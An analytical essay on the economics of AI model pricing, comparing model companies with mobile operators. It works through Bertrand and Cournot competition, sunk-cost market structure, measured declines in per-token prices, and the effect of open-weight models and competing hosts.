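Telecoms operators have healthy cash margins but can still disappoint investors, because much of the cash goes on capital spending and spectrum. Their EBITDA margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest, tax and wear on equipment, has averaged 35% over the past ten years, according to GSMA Intelligence. Of the $35 left from every $100 of revenue, capital spending takes about $15 and spectrum about $7, leaving roughly $13 for lenders, tax and shareholders. This is a rough sum, since the three figures come from slightly different groups of companies.

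Operators tend to have more power over prices when they have fewer competitors. In India, the newcomer's cheap 4G drove most of its rivals to merge or close, and the three large private operators remaining have since raised prices several times. The United States has had three national operators since T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020. All three performed strongly in late 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Global Telecom Revenue Reaches $1.85 Trillion in 2025*. They make up 43% of MSCI's world telecoms index, which rose 32.5% in the year to April 2025 while world shares rose 11.8%. One good year doesn't prove that mergers caused the improvement, but it does show that the industry's returns are not permanently low.

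The Dutch case suggests that consolidation protects operators from each other but does little to stop a company in another layer from offering a substitute. The three operators were few enough to raise data prices at about the same time, but they could not stop the decline of text messaging.

Some operators have also found other things to sell. Across 16 large groups, 27% of revenue in 2023 came from outside traditional telecoms, according to GSMA Intelligence.

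### How far selling bits resembles selling tokens

Evans's comparison rests partly on how both industries charge. The number of bits or tokens sold reflects the seller's cost but shows almost nothing about the value to the buyer. People paid 20 cents for a 140-byte text message, or about $1,400 per megabyte, but nobody would have paid that rate to watch a video. Similarly, a model can use far more tokens on a trivial software fault than on advice that saves a company millions. Mobile operators settled on flat-rate plans with a cap, which kept use roughly in line with capacity. Evans expects token pricing to move towards some kind of bundle too.

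AI applications usually pay model companies by the token, so more use brings in more revenue, whereas WhatsApp paid KPN nothing. Model companies lose this advantage over mobile operators when they sell flat monthly subscriptions. Operators are better protected from new competitors because nobody can start a mobile network without spectrum, but open-weight models let newcomers enter the AI market without a licence.

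Mobile operators and model companies differ most in what their spending buys. An operator spends money to carry more data faster, but a message is the same whether it travels over 2G or 5G. A model company's spending can produce a model that does work the previous one could not, and customers may pay more for that. The new model may even take over some of the work of the applications built on it, whereas no network upgrade ever did the work of a messaging app.

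Ericsson reports that mobile networks became hundreds of times faster in the decade to 2021, enough for people to watch television on their phones. Customers did not pay more for the extra speed, because competing operators offered it at around the same time. Similarly, an AI company will be able to charge more for a better model only while competitors can't match it.

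## When does competition push the price of a model down to its running cost?

How far rivals push a price down depends on how alike their products are, how much each can supply and what it costs to enter the market. In a hypothetical example, two model companies, A and B, each spend $4 billion on training and then serve 1,000 trillion tokens at a marginal cost of $2 per million, or $2 billion in all. To break even, each must take in $6 billion, or $6 per million tokens.

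### Two companies with the same model

Suppose buyers see no difference between the two models and always choose the cheaper one. Both companies start at $6. If A cuts its price to $5.90, it wins all of B's customers, serves 2,000 trillion tokens and makes a profit of $3.8 billion after training. B now has no revenue, so it cuts to $5.80. Each company gains by undercutting the other while the price is clearly above $2, but below $2 it would lose money on every token. The price therefore falls to about $2, where each company covers its server costs but loses the $4 billion it spent on training.

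Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) shows that if prices move in fixed steps, the price can settle at most two steps above cost with two sellers, and at most one step above with three or more. If A and B price in whole cents, the price can settle no higher than $2.02, which gives each of them $20 million towards a $4 billion bill. A third or a twentieth seller would barely change the price, so a model company gets little protection from having only a few rivals that can match it.

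But A and B compete again every year, and each knows that the other can retaliate. While both charge $6, each has $4 billion a year left after running costs. A could take nearly $8 billion for one year by undercutting B, but a price war would then leave it with nothing. A does better by keeping its price at $6 if it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. For n equal sellers, the threshold is (n − 1)/n (Polo, 2019, *Entry games and free entry equilibria*), so it rises to two thirds with three sellers and nine tenths with ten. The big American mobile operators may have raised text message prices in this way, without any agreement.

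Model companies post their list prices, so a rival can match a cut within days, which discourages companies from cutting. Privately negotiated discounts weaken this effect because rivals can't see them. The threat of a price war also does little to deter a company that needs cash now or expects to have a much better model by next year.

### How much is a difference between models worth?

Most buyers don't switch for a small saving, because one model suits their work better than another. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula for the price that earns a seller the most in such a market. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

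(p − c)/p = 1/(λ(1 − S))

p is the price and c is the marginal cost, so the left side is the gross margin. λ (lambda) measures how sensitive buyers are to price, and S is the company's market share. λ(1 − S) is roughly the percentage of usage a company loses when it raises its price by 1%.

Suppose λ is 3, A and B each have 40% of the market, and open-weight models have the rest. Then λ(1 − S) is 1.8, the gross margin is 56% and the price is $4.50. Raising that price by 1% adds 4.5 cents to a margin of $2.50, or 1.8% more per token, but reduces use by 1.8%, so the two effects cancel out. Either a small rise from $4 or a small cut from $5 would increase profit.

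A and B now charge more than twice their running cost, but each still loses $1.5 billion because the $2.5 billion it earns above running cost doesn't cover its $4 billion of training. If buyers were ten times as sensitive to price, the formula would give a price of $2.12, close to the Bertrand result.

A company with a larger share can charge more, because a customer who looks for an alternative is more likely to choose another of its models. The table keeps λ at 3 and volume at 1,000 trillion tokens.

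| Market share | Price per million tokens | Left after running costs | Profit or loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.43 | $1.43 billion | −$2.57 billion |
| 40% | $4.50 | $2.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 50% | $6.00 | $4 billion | 0 |
| 60% | $12.00 | $10 billion | $6 billion |

Fixing the volume isolates the effect of price, but volume also depends on market share and on price itself. A company that went from 40% to 50% of the same market would serve 1,250 trillion tokens, so at $6 it would make $1 billion instead of breaking even. But customers use fewer tokens when the price rises, and Zhang and colleagues' full formula has an extra term for this. If each remaining customer used 0.5% fewer tokens for every 1% increase in price, the best price at a 50% share would be $4.

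The $12 in the last row is the least reliable figure, because the formula's price rises without limit as the share approaches two thirds, whereas real customers would do without or find another supplier. The choice of λ matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues' estimates run from 0.69 to about 2, which would mean more pricing power than in this example.

At the other extreme, a company with a tiny share would still charge about $3, 50% more than its running cost. Polo finds the same pattern in a similar economic model. As the number of sellers grows, the price stays above cost, but each company sells so little that its profit approaches zero. Differences between language models therefore keep the price of each token above its running cost, but they don't ensure that any company recovers the cost of training.

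Training costs don't appear in the formula because a company has already spent that money when it sets its price. Actual prices do rise with training costs, however. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compared 18 models and found that 1% more spending on training went with a 0.43% higher price. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost 63 times as much to train as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, a gap that would typically go with a price about six times as high. Prices probably rise with training costs because models that cost more to train tend to be better, and buyers pay for quality. The 0.43% estimate is rough because it is based on so few models, and training cost explains only about a fifth of the variation in price.

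### When computing power is scarce

A company gains from undercutting only if it can serve the customers it wins. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) studied two companies that sell the same product but must build capacity before they compete on price. In their model, the price ends well above cost, at the level Augustin Cournot derived in 1838 for companies that choose how much to sell and let the market set the price.

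To apply this to A and B, suppose that nobody buys at $14 per million tokens and that every $4 off the price adds 1,000 trillion tokens of use. The $2 is now the cost of servers, which the companies have to order in advance. Each then orders enough servers for 1,000 trillion tokens and charges $6, and both break even although their models are identical.

Neither can do better by itself. If A cut its price, it would attract customers it couldn't serve and earn less from the ones it has. If it charged $7, it would lose a quarter of its sales, and its revenue would fall from $6 billion to $5.25 billion. If it ordered a quarter more servers, the extra tokens would push the price down to $5, and A would have $3.75 billion left after paying for servers, down from $4 billion.

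This supports Evans's view that a shortage of computing power is holding model prices up, and it shows why companies could lose so much when the shortage ends. If each company had enough servers to supply the whole market, they would return to Bertrand competition, and the price could fall further than before. Suppose $1.50 of the $2 goes on servers that A has to pay for whether or not it uses them. Only 50 cents then depends on use, so the price could fall to 50 cents. A would recover neither its server payments nor the $4 billion, much as the fibre carriers couldn't recover the cost of their trenches.

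With a smaller surplus, the price may not settle. Kreps and Scheinkman found that each company does best to vary its price unpredictably, because a rival could undercut any price it stuck to. The company with more capacity tends to charge more.

Capacity limits protect prices only if they are hard to get round. In *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes*, Boccard and Wauthy (2000) assume companies can produce beyond their capacity at an extra cost per unit. The Cournot result is certain to hold when that extra cost is above the Cournot price, which is $6 here. A model company that can rent spare servers cheaply at short notice has no real capacity limit, so prices are best protected when every data centre is full. Kreps and Scheinkman didn't claim to describe any real industry. They thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Bertrand or Cournot was right, since the answer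 depends on the details of the market.

One of those details is who owns the servers. A keeps the benefit of a shortage only if it has fixed its costs in advance. Otherwise its supplier can raise that cost from $2 towards $6 and take most of the gain.

### Why a larger market may not bring more sellers

If B could foresee a price of $2, it would not spend $4 billion on training. A would then have the market to itself and could charge far more than $6. Polo concludes more generally that the more fiercely companies compete on price, the fewer of them enter. A price war between models that are expensive to train therefore happens only if some companies misjudged the market or expect to earn their money elsewhere.

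The threat of a newcomer might keep A's price down even without B. In the theory of contestable markets, which Polo also covers, a lone seller keeps its price low because a rival could enter, undercut it for a while and leave without loss. This only works if the rival can recover most of its investment when it leaves. A failed model company could resell its servers, but it would struggle to resell a model that others had overtaken.

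Companies choose how much to spend on training, and a larger market gives them reason to spend more. Growth should make room for more sellers if a competitive model always costs $4 billion, but it may not if that figure rises with the market. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, meaning money that a company chooses to spend to win customers and can't get back. His *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007) examines the idea in twenty food and drink markets across six countries, where much of this spending goes on advertising. According to the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, companies start to escalate their spending once the market passes a certain size, and the number of sellers can even fall as the market grows.

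Polo describes a simple version, by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which the price is fixed and companies compete only by spending. A number γ (gamma) measures how strongly customers respond to this spending. When γ is 1, a company that spends twice as much as a rival gets twice as many customers. When γ is 1.5, it gets 2.8 times as many. Suppose the price is $6, the whole market is 2,000 trillion tokens and γ is 1.5. After running costs, the companies have $8 billion to share.

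| Number of companies | Each has left after running costs | Each spends on training | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | $2.67 billion | $2.67 billion | 0 |
| 4 | $2 billion | $2.25 billion | −$0.25 billion |

The market has room for three companies. If it grows tenfold, each spends ten times as much, and there is still room for only three. The limit on the number of companies in a very large market is γ/(γ − 1), so it would be two if γ were 2. If γ is 1 or less, there is no limit, and more companies can enter as the market grows. γ would be that low if extra training brought in few extra customers, which is close to Evans's question about whether the frontier will keep moving.

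Having few rivals doesn't make the survivors rich. With three companies in the table, training takes all of the $8 billion.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicted that few companies would sell the most advanced models, partly because the same model can, with only minor changes, do tasks as different as planning a holiday and checking code. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) describes a similar market, in which models are becoming more alike but only companies that can sustain massive investment can compete. Meta's and xAI's return to the leaderboards in 2026 fits this description, since both could afford the investment.

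*Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* studied 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This is probably because a company that can't recover its investment has little to gain by leaving. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, unprofitable producers mostly survived outside the US Gulf Coast, while stronger price competition on the coast drove out old and inefficient plants sooner.

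Model companies look more like the Gulf Coast producers, since they sell over the internet to customers almost anywhere. But a chemical plant can run for decades, whereas a model company has to keep paying for new models to hold its position. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash, as happened with the failed fibre networks. If so, a period of ruinously low prices could leave the survivors with more power to raise them.

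### Who gains when models become cheap?

Several well-known arguments hold that when one product becomes cheap, profit moves to a scarce product used alongside it. Teece, for example, argues that when rivals can easily copy an invention, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets needed to sell it. EMI invented the CT scanner but lost the market to companies such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment. If rivals can match a new model within months, its developer is in a similar position to EMI unless it also owns complementary assets that they lack.

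In 2003 the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen proposed a "law of conservation of attractive profits". While a product isn't good enough for its customers, a company that designs all the parts together can make a better one and charge more for it. Once the product is good enough, many companies can assemble it from standard parts, and profit moves to whichever part still limits performance. In personal computers, the companies that assembled the machines earned thin margins, while Microsoft and Intel prospered.

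Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, described the same process as a business strategy in 2002. *Laws of Tech* suggests that he probably took the idea from a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. Two products are complements if people use them together, such as cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises, so a company has reason to make its product's complements cheap. A cloud company can give away a good model and earn its money from the servers that run it. If B is such a company, it can charge $2 indefinitely, and A can't count on outlasting it.

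Versions of this argument are popular again. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) expect frontier models to become commodities within months and the most lasting wealth to go to whoever holds the positions that AI has to pass through to be useful. In *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*, Manchon (2026) writes that value is moving to scarce things that executives don't measure.

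The weakness of all these arguments is that they don't show which neighbour will gain. Suppose a coding tool charges $8 for work that uses a million tokens, pays A $6 and keeps $2. Competition then cuts A's price to $2, which frees $4. If customers have no good alternative to the tool, the tool company can keep the $4. If ten similar tools compete, their customers get it through lower prices. If servers are scarce, the companies that rent them out can raise their charges until a million tokens cost nearly $6 again, and the tool company and its customers save almost nothing.

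Christensen's word "conservation" is also too strong, because the profit can disappear. When WhatsApp replaced the text message, most of the money stayed with the people who sent the messages. A scarce position is also not always safe. The Baby Bells owned the local lines that long-distance carriers needed, and their shares still fell heavily in 2002. Manidis and Roberts point out that the great railroad fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive, but it is easy to identify the scarce position in hindsight.

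To make a useful forecast, an analyst has to ask how many sellers each layer of the AI supply chain has, how easily customers can replace them and whether companies in neighbouring layers could enter that layer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the chain, argues for judging market power layer by layer. It also warns that having few sellers doesn't prove market power, since a good company may simply have won more customers.

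A model company can also sell its own applications. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) uses a formal model to show how such a company can profit by giving rival applications worse terms for access to its language model. But the formal model assumes one dominant supplier, while the paper counts three major ones selling to businesses in April 2026. A supplier would find it much harder to impose worse terms on an application company that could switch to either of the other two.

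### Interchangeable models can still be expensive to build

How alike models are and how much it costs to build one are separate questions, though people often treat a commodity as something that anyone can make. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) combines the possible answers into four scenarios.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Does entry take a lot of capital? | Who gains, besides computing and chip suppliers |
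|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | Some application companies |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | No | Companies with private data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | Yes | The frontier model companies |

Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario would justify the frontier companies' high valuations. That may be too pessimistic about the Brent Crude AI scenario, named after a widely traded type of crude oil, because A and B could charge $6 for identical models while computing power was limited. How well they did would depend on how much capacity they and their rivals built, and on whether they or their suppliers captured the gains from a shortage.

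The two questions also affect each other over time. Companies raise their training budgets, and with them the cost of entry, because buyers reward a better model. If buyers stopped noticing the difference, companies would have little reason to keep raising them, and cheaper methods could let more competitors in. Brent Crude AI might then turn into Generic AI, unless matching the existing models remained expensive.

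Gahntz also expects suppliers of computing power and chips to win in every scenario. They get paid whichever model customers choose, but only while someone can afford to keep ordering from them. Lucent and Nortel lost orders in the telecoms crash when their buyers ran short of money.

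## How far have model prices fallen, and what do open-weight models do to them?

Estimates of how fast model prices are falling range from almost nothing to more than 90% a year, mainly because they measure different things. A customer who keeps using the same model rarely gets a price cut, but one who is happy with last year's quality can usually buy it for much less this year. Both facts matter to a model company, since the first is about the price of a model it has already paid to train and the second is about how soon a rival can sell something equally good for less.

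### Why the same market gives several answers

Suppose that in January everyone uses a model called Old, which costs $4 per million tokens. By June two more models are on sale. New is better than Old and also costs $4, while Small is as good as Old and costs $1. Everyone has stopped using Old, and customers now send 80% of their tokens to New and 20% to Small. Old still costs $4, so the price of a given model has not changed. The average price paid has fallen 15%, to $3.40. The price of a model as good as Old has fallen 75%, to $1.

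Zhang and colleagues calculated all three measures for paid models on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026, and the results were much like the example. The matched-model index, which follows each version's posted price from week to week, fell 14% a year if every version counts equally, but rose about 11% a year if heavily used versions count for more. The average price paid fell 17% a year. The price of a fixed level of capability fell 71% a year, which means it halved in less than seven months.

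That last figure comes from a hedonic index, which separates the price of a product from the value of its features. In outline, Zhang and colleagues fit this equation to the prices of all the versions on sale:

log(price) = week + a × log(capability) + b × log(speed) + c × log(context) + …

Context is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Other terms account for whether a model is open-weight and whether it reasons step by step before it answers. The numbers a, b and c measure how much buyers typically pay for each feature. The "week" term is what remains, the price that week of a model whose features stay the same.

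The decline comes almost entirely from new models. Developers changed a version's list price in only 3.5% of the weeks it was on sale, and changes to popular versions were as likely to be rises as cuts. Two rises account for most of the increase in the weighted index. Google more than tripled the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash in August 2026, both after customers had adopted the model at a promotional price. Competition therefore takes customers away from an existing model more than it lowers the model's price.

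*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different dataset of 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. The average posted price of the models in the index rose, so the whole fall in the price of capability came from better models at similar prices.

| What the index follows | Zhang and colleagues, February 2024 to October 2026 | Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 |
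|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed level of capability | −71% a year | −40% a year |
| Average price | −17% a year (paid by buyers) | +7% a year (posted by sellers) |
| Price of the same model over time | −14% a year, or +11% weighted by use | −7% a year |

The 71% and 40% figures differ partly because Zhu's period leaves out 2024, when several companies launched much cheaper models. Zhang and colleagues also weight prices by use, while Zhu uses only posted prices. The 40% figure is a cautious estimate, and other ways of handling errors in the capability scores give figures from 29% to 59%.

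Benchmark scores are the weak point of any price index that relies on them. Zhu found signs that developers had trained models on material from six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under one method it cut the estimated price fall by at least half. Unlike a ranking, a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which benchmarks measure badly.

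Zhu also lists several estimates that track the price of the cheapest model able to reach a given benchmark score, and these show much steeper falls. One puts the fall at about tenfold a year, another at five to tenfold, and a third at anywhere from nine to 900 times a year, depending on the score. They show how little a buyer willing to shop around can now spend for a given score, but they are a weaker guide to what model companies earn, because many customers don't buy the cheapest model that would do.

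Prices have also fallen in bursts. February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline in Zhu's index. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the index in February, and two small versions of GPT-5 entered in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, but its data end just as OpenAI began to cut prices sharply.

### Why bills can fall faster than list prices

The 83% drop in OpenRouter's average price per token during 2026 is far steeper than the long-run average decline of 17% a year. Late price cuts and a move to cheaper models probably explain part of it. Caching explains another part. A coding tool sends the model much of the same text at every step, and the model company can store the work its servers have done on that text and charge less for it. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, according to *Sol now costs over 20%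 less*, a post on the company's developer forum.

With AI agents, nearly all of the input can be cached text. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026) tested whether agents could build climate models. In the main run of each system, between 93% and 99% of the tokens sent to the model came from the cache. If 98% of the input is cached and cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the list price, a customer pays an average of 12% of the list price for input. This lower price needn't reduce the seller's margin, because cached text also takes less work to process.

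Borri and colleagues use data on what OpenRouter's customers actually paid, and find that the price of a token fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026. An earlier study based on list prices had found that the price was roughly constant.

### From $60 to 10 cents

Longer comparisons, starting in 2020, show larger falls. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* uses these prices to show a 600-fold fall. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the same $60 with the $1 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna at its launch in July 2026, and so finds a 60-fold fall over a longer period. Both papers compare the leading model of 2020 with a later model that was among the cheapest when it was released. Since the later models are far better than GPT-3, these comparisons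 understate the fall in the price of GPT-3-level quality, but they overstate the fall in the price of the best model available.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* therefore also estimates separate price trends for cheap, mid-priced and flagship models. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models, a fall of about 47% a year, and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, a fall of about 36% a year. Both rates are faster than the two-year halving associated with Moore's law in computer chips. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, and time explained only 3% of their variation.

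These trends are rough. They come from 62 price records, and even for cheap models, time explains only about a fifth of the variation. The groups are also defined by price. A flagship has to cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so if a company launches its best model at $4, the flagship trend leaves out that price cut.

List prices seem to have started falling faster in May 2024. That month OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14. OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o-mini at $0.15.

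### What companies charge now

*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives many companies' list prices, collected on 22 September 2026. Input is the text a customer sends to the model, and output is the text the model writes.

| Model | Company | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
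| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Grok 4.7, shorter requests | xAI | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 |

The most expensive models in the table cost 20 times as much as the cheapest, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs twice as much again. OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 have the same price, which suggests that the two companies watch each other closely. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. DeepSeek already charges twice as much at peak hours, possibly because it is short of servers then.

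OpenAI has made the sharpest recent cuts. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced on 30 July that GPT‑5.6 Luna would cost 80% less, with input falling from $1 to $0.20 and output from $6 to $1.20. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that Luna had launched only three weeks earlier. In September, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6 Luna at about half the reduced price. In less than three months, the price of OpenAI's cheapest current model had fallen by 90% for input and 92% for output.

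OpenAI says it was passing on efficiency gains, and it gives figures for two of them. It says that rewriting low-level software cut the cost of serving a model by 20%, and that experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate, together they reduce the cost of a token by about 30%, far short of 80%. OpenAI also credits years of other improvements, without giving figures, but it may have accepted a lower margin too. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) reports that the cuts came amid competition from cheaper Chinese models and customers' growing worries about cost.

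The cuts soon reached more capable models. OpenAI kept the price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged in July, then lowered it in August from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described this as a promotion that would last at least until 21 November. A month later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price and told Franzen that the new prices were permanent. This round of cuts excluded only Astra, the flagship above Sol.

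A cheap model can also come close to a recent flagship in performance. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares OpenAI's Luna with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much when Luna came out. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lower on the other 14. Its greatest weakness was finding details in very long texts, where it scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. OpenAI's own cheap models therefore limit what it can charge for its expensive ones, even without competition from other companies.

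### What a finished task costs

Customers want a correct answer or a working program, and models use very different numbers of tokens to produce one. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. A lower price per token saves the customer nothing if the next model uses proportionally more tokens.

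*Razavi-Bench* found that the median cost of a correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents on questions that both older and recent models answered correctly. That saving came from cheap models that could now answer questions they used to get wrong. For any one question, the cost of a correct answer went up, because the length of answers grew faster than the price of tokens fell. But the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, since a buyer could now pick a cheaper model.

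Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task at constant quality, but the test is weak because it applies token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman, whose 2026 study Zhu cites, find that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They track the cheapest way to complete the task, so their figure does not measure the change in a typical customer's bill.

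*Razavi-Bench* also shows where customers still have a reason to pay more. Models can now answer nearly two thirds of its questions reliably for about a cent each. A score of 88% costs less than $3 for all 150 answers, and a score of 95% costs about $8. Gaining another 3.5 points, to reach the highest score, costs $20 more.

### How a free model limits the price of a better one

Companies can sell an open-weight model without paying to train it, so its price should settle near the cost of running it. That price limits what other companies can charge for a better model.

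The price ceiling depends on the job. Suppose an open-weight model attempts a task for $0.50 and fails one time in five, and each failure takes $10 of a person's time to fix. The average cost is $2.50 per task. A closed model that fails one time in ten saves an average of $1 in repairs per task, so a customer would pay up to $1.50 for it, three times the price of the open one. If a failure costs $100, the customer would pay up to $10.50. If both models always succeed, the closed one can't sell for more than $0.50.

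Better open-weight models lower this ceiling. If the next open-weight model fails 12% of the time, the most the closed model can charge in the first case drops from $1.50 to $0.70, and its maker can restore the old price only by improving the closed model. Open-weight models should therefore lower prices most for easy, low-risk work. OpenAI sells Luna for roughly this kind of work, and its *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the model as one for high-volume work where cost matters. Luna's successor, at $0.10 for input, is even cheaper than DeepSeek's small model, so a closed model can compete on price when its maker wants those customers.

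The best-known test of this argument came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. It concludes that market power, not cost, had kept the price of reasoning models high.

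Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, treating R1 as the end of the case for expensive training. DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on training, whereas the head of Anthropic had predicted that frontier models would soon cost billions. Grogan argues that the techniques behind the saving were public, so no company could own the advantage. But DeepSeek's cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, according to its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. Leading companies have also kept raising their spending since, which they would have little reason to do if $6 million bought the same result.

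Rivals also made few price cuts. Zhang and colleagues counted 17 cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter in the eight weeks after R1's release, and five of those were DeepSeek's own. Prices changed less often than at other times. The models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's became 9% cheaper on average, while the cheapest became 5% more expensive. The pressure appeared instead in the prices of new models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which joined Zhu's index in February 2025, helped make that month's fall one of the two largest.

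### Who pays for open-weight models, and how good are they?

Mozilla's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months is an average, and on some tasks there is no gap. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on a cybersecurity benchmark under two sets of rules, and an open-weight model came first under each. GLM-5.3-flash led when models could exchange up to 300 messages, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led when the limit was 70. The leaders' scores were too close to rank them reliably, since scores also varied between runs of the same model. Among these leaders, the more expensive models did not perform measurably better.

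Other tests show a clear gap. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October.

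Open-weight models are not always cheap to run. GLM-5.3-flash finished the cybersecurity benchmark for $2, while Kimi K3's winning run cost $27. In *SciExam for ENSO*, Kimi K3's main run cost $43.69 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's cost $2.43. Kimi used about twice as many input tokens, and its total cost per input token was about nine times as high.

The companies that train open-weight models have different reasons to give them away. Amazon and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, earn money from the servers that run the models. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm, so its backer had another source of income. Moonshot and Mistral have no large cloud business and need customers to buy from them even though the weights are free.

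Zhang and colleagues compared what developers charged for their own open-weight models with the cheapest price from another company running the same weights. The developer was more expensive 86% of the time, and its median price was about 3.7 times as high. If the cheapest price is close to the cost of running the model, the typical developer's gross margin was 73%. Margins calculated this way ranged from 83% for Alibaba to 10% for DeepSeek, with Mistral at 66% and Moonshot at 19%. A company can therefore publish its weights and still charge well above cost, although DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly didn't.

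Free weights also help a company's models become a standard. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers that used a single family of models, 22% used Qwen, about half of those that used an open-weight family. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS appeared in 0.7%. Researchers are not typical customers, because they often need the weights, but tools and methods built around Qwen make it easier for others to adopt. Grogan adds a political motive, which is that a government that holds the weights can keep using a model whatever its developer later decides.

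None of these reasons guarantees that the releases will continue. Nobody can withdraw weights that others have already downloaded, but an old open model limits prices less as closed models improve. Open models will therefore keep prices low only while someone keeps paying to train new ones.

### Why companies selling the same weights charge different prices

Hosts, the companies that run open-weight models for customers, are the closest thing in AI to sellers of an identical product. Zhang and colleagues counted 41 hosts on OpenRouter in December 2024 and 74 in July 2026. In theory, even two hosts offering the same model could push its price down to the cost of running it.

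Prices for the same open model have not converged across hosts. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open models. For one small Llama model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, although every host got every answer right on a simple classification task. On the same task with a DeepSeek model, the slowest host took 68 times as long as the fastest.

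Companies that host the same open-weight model don't all provide the same service. They use different software, and some store the model's parameters with less precision to save memory. They also differ in how many requests they process together and how long they let a request run. One larger Llama model's accuracy on maths problems ranged from 40% to 75% depending on the host. On one host, that model did nearly as well as on the others at knowledge questions but very badly at problems that took several steps.

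Hosts that charged more usually replied faster, but they were not reliably more accurate or less likely to fail requests. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host was more than five percentage points less accurate than the best one. That weakens the 73% margin estimate, because the cheapest host may be selling a worse product. But a customer who tested the hosts and chose the cheapest accurate one typically paid half what the most expensive host charged. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) similarly calculates that automatic switching between hosts would have cut the bill for one Qwen model by 38% compared with the official price.

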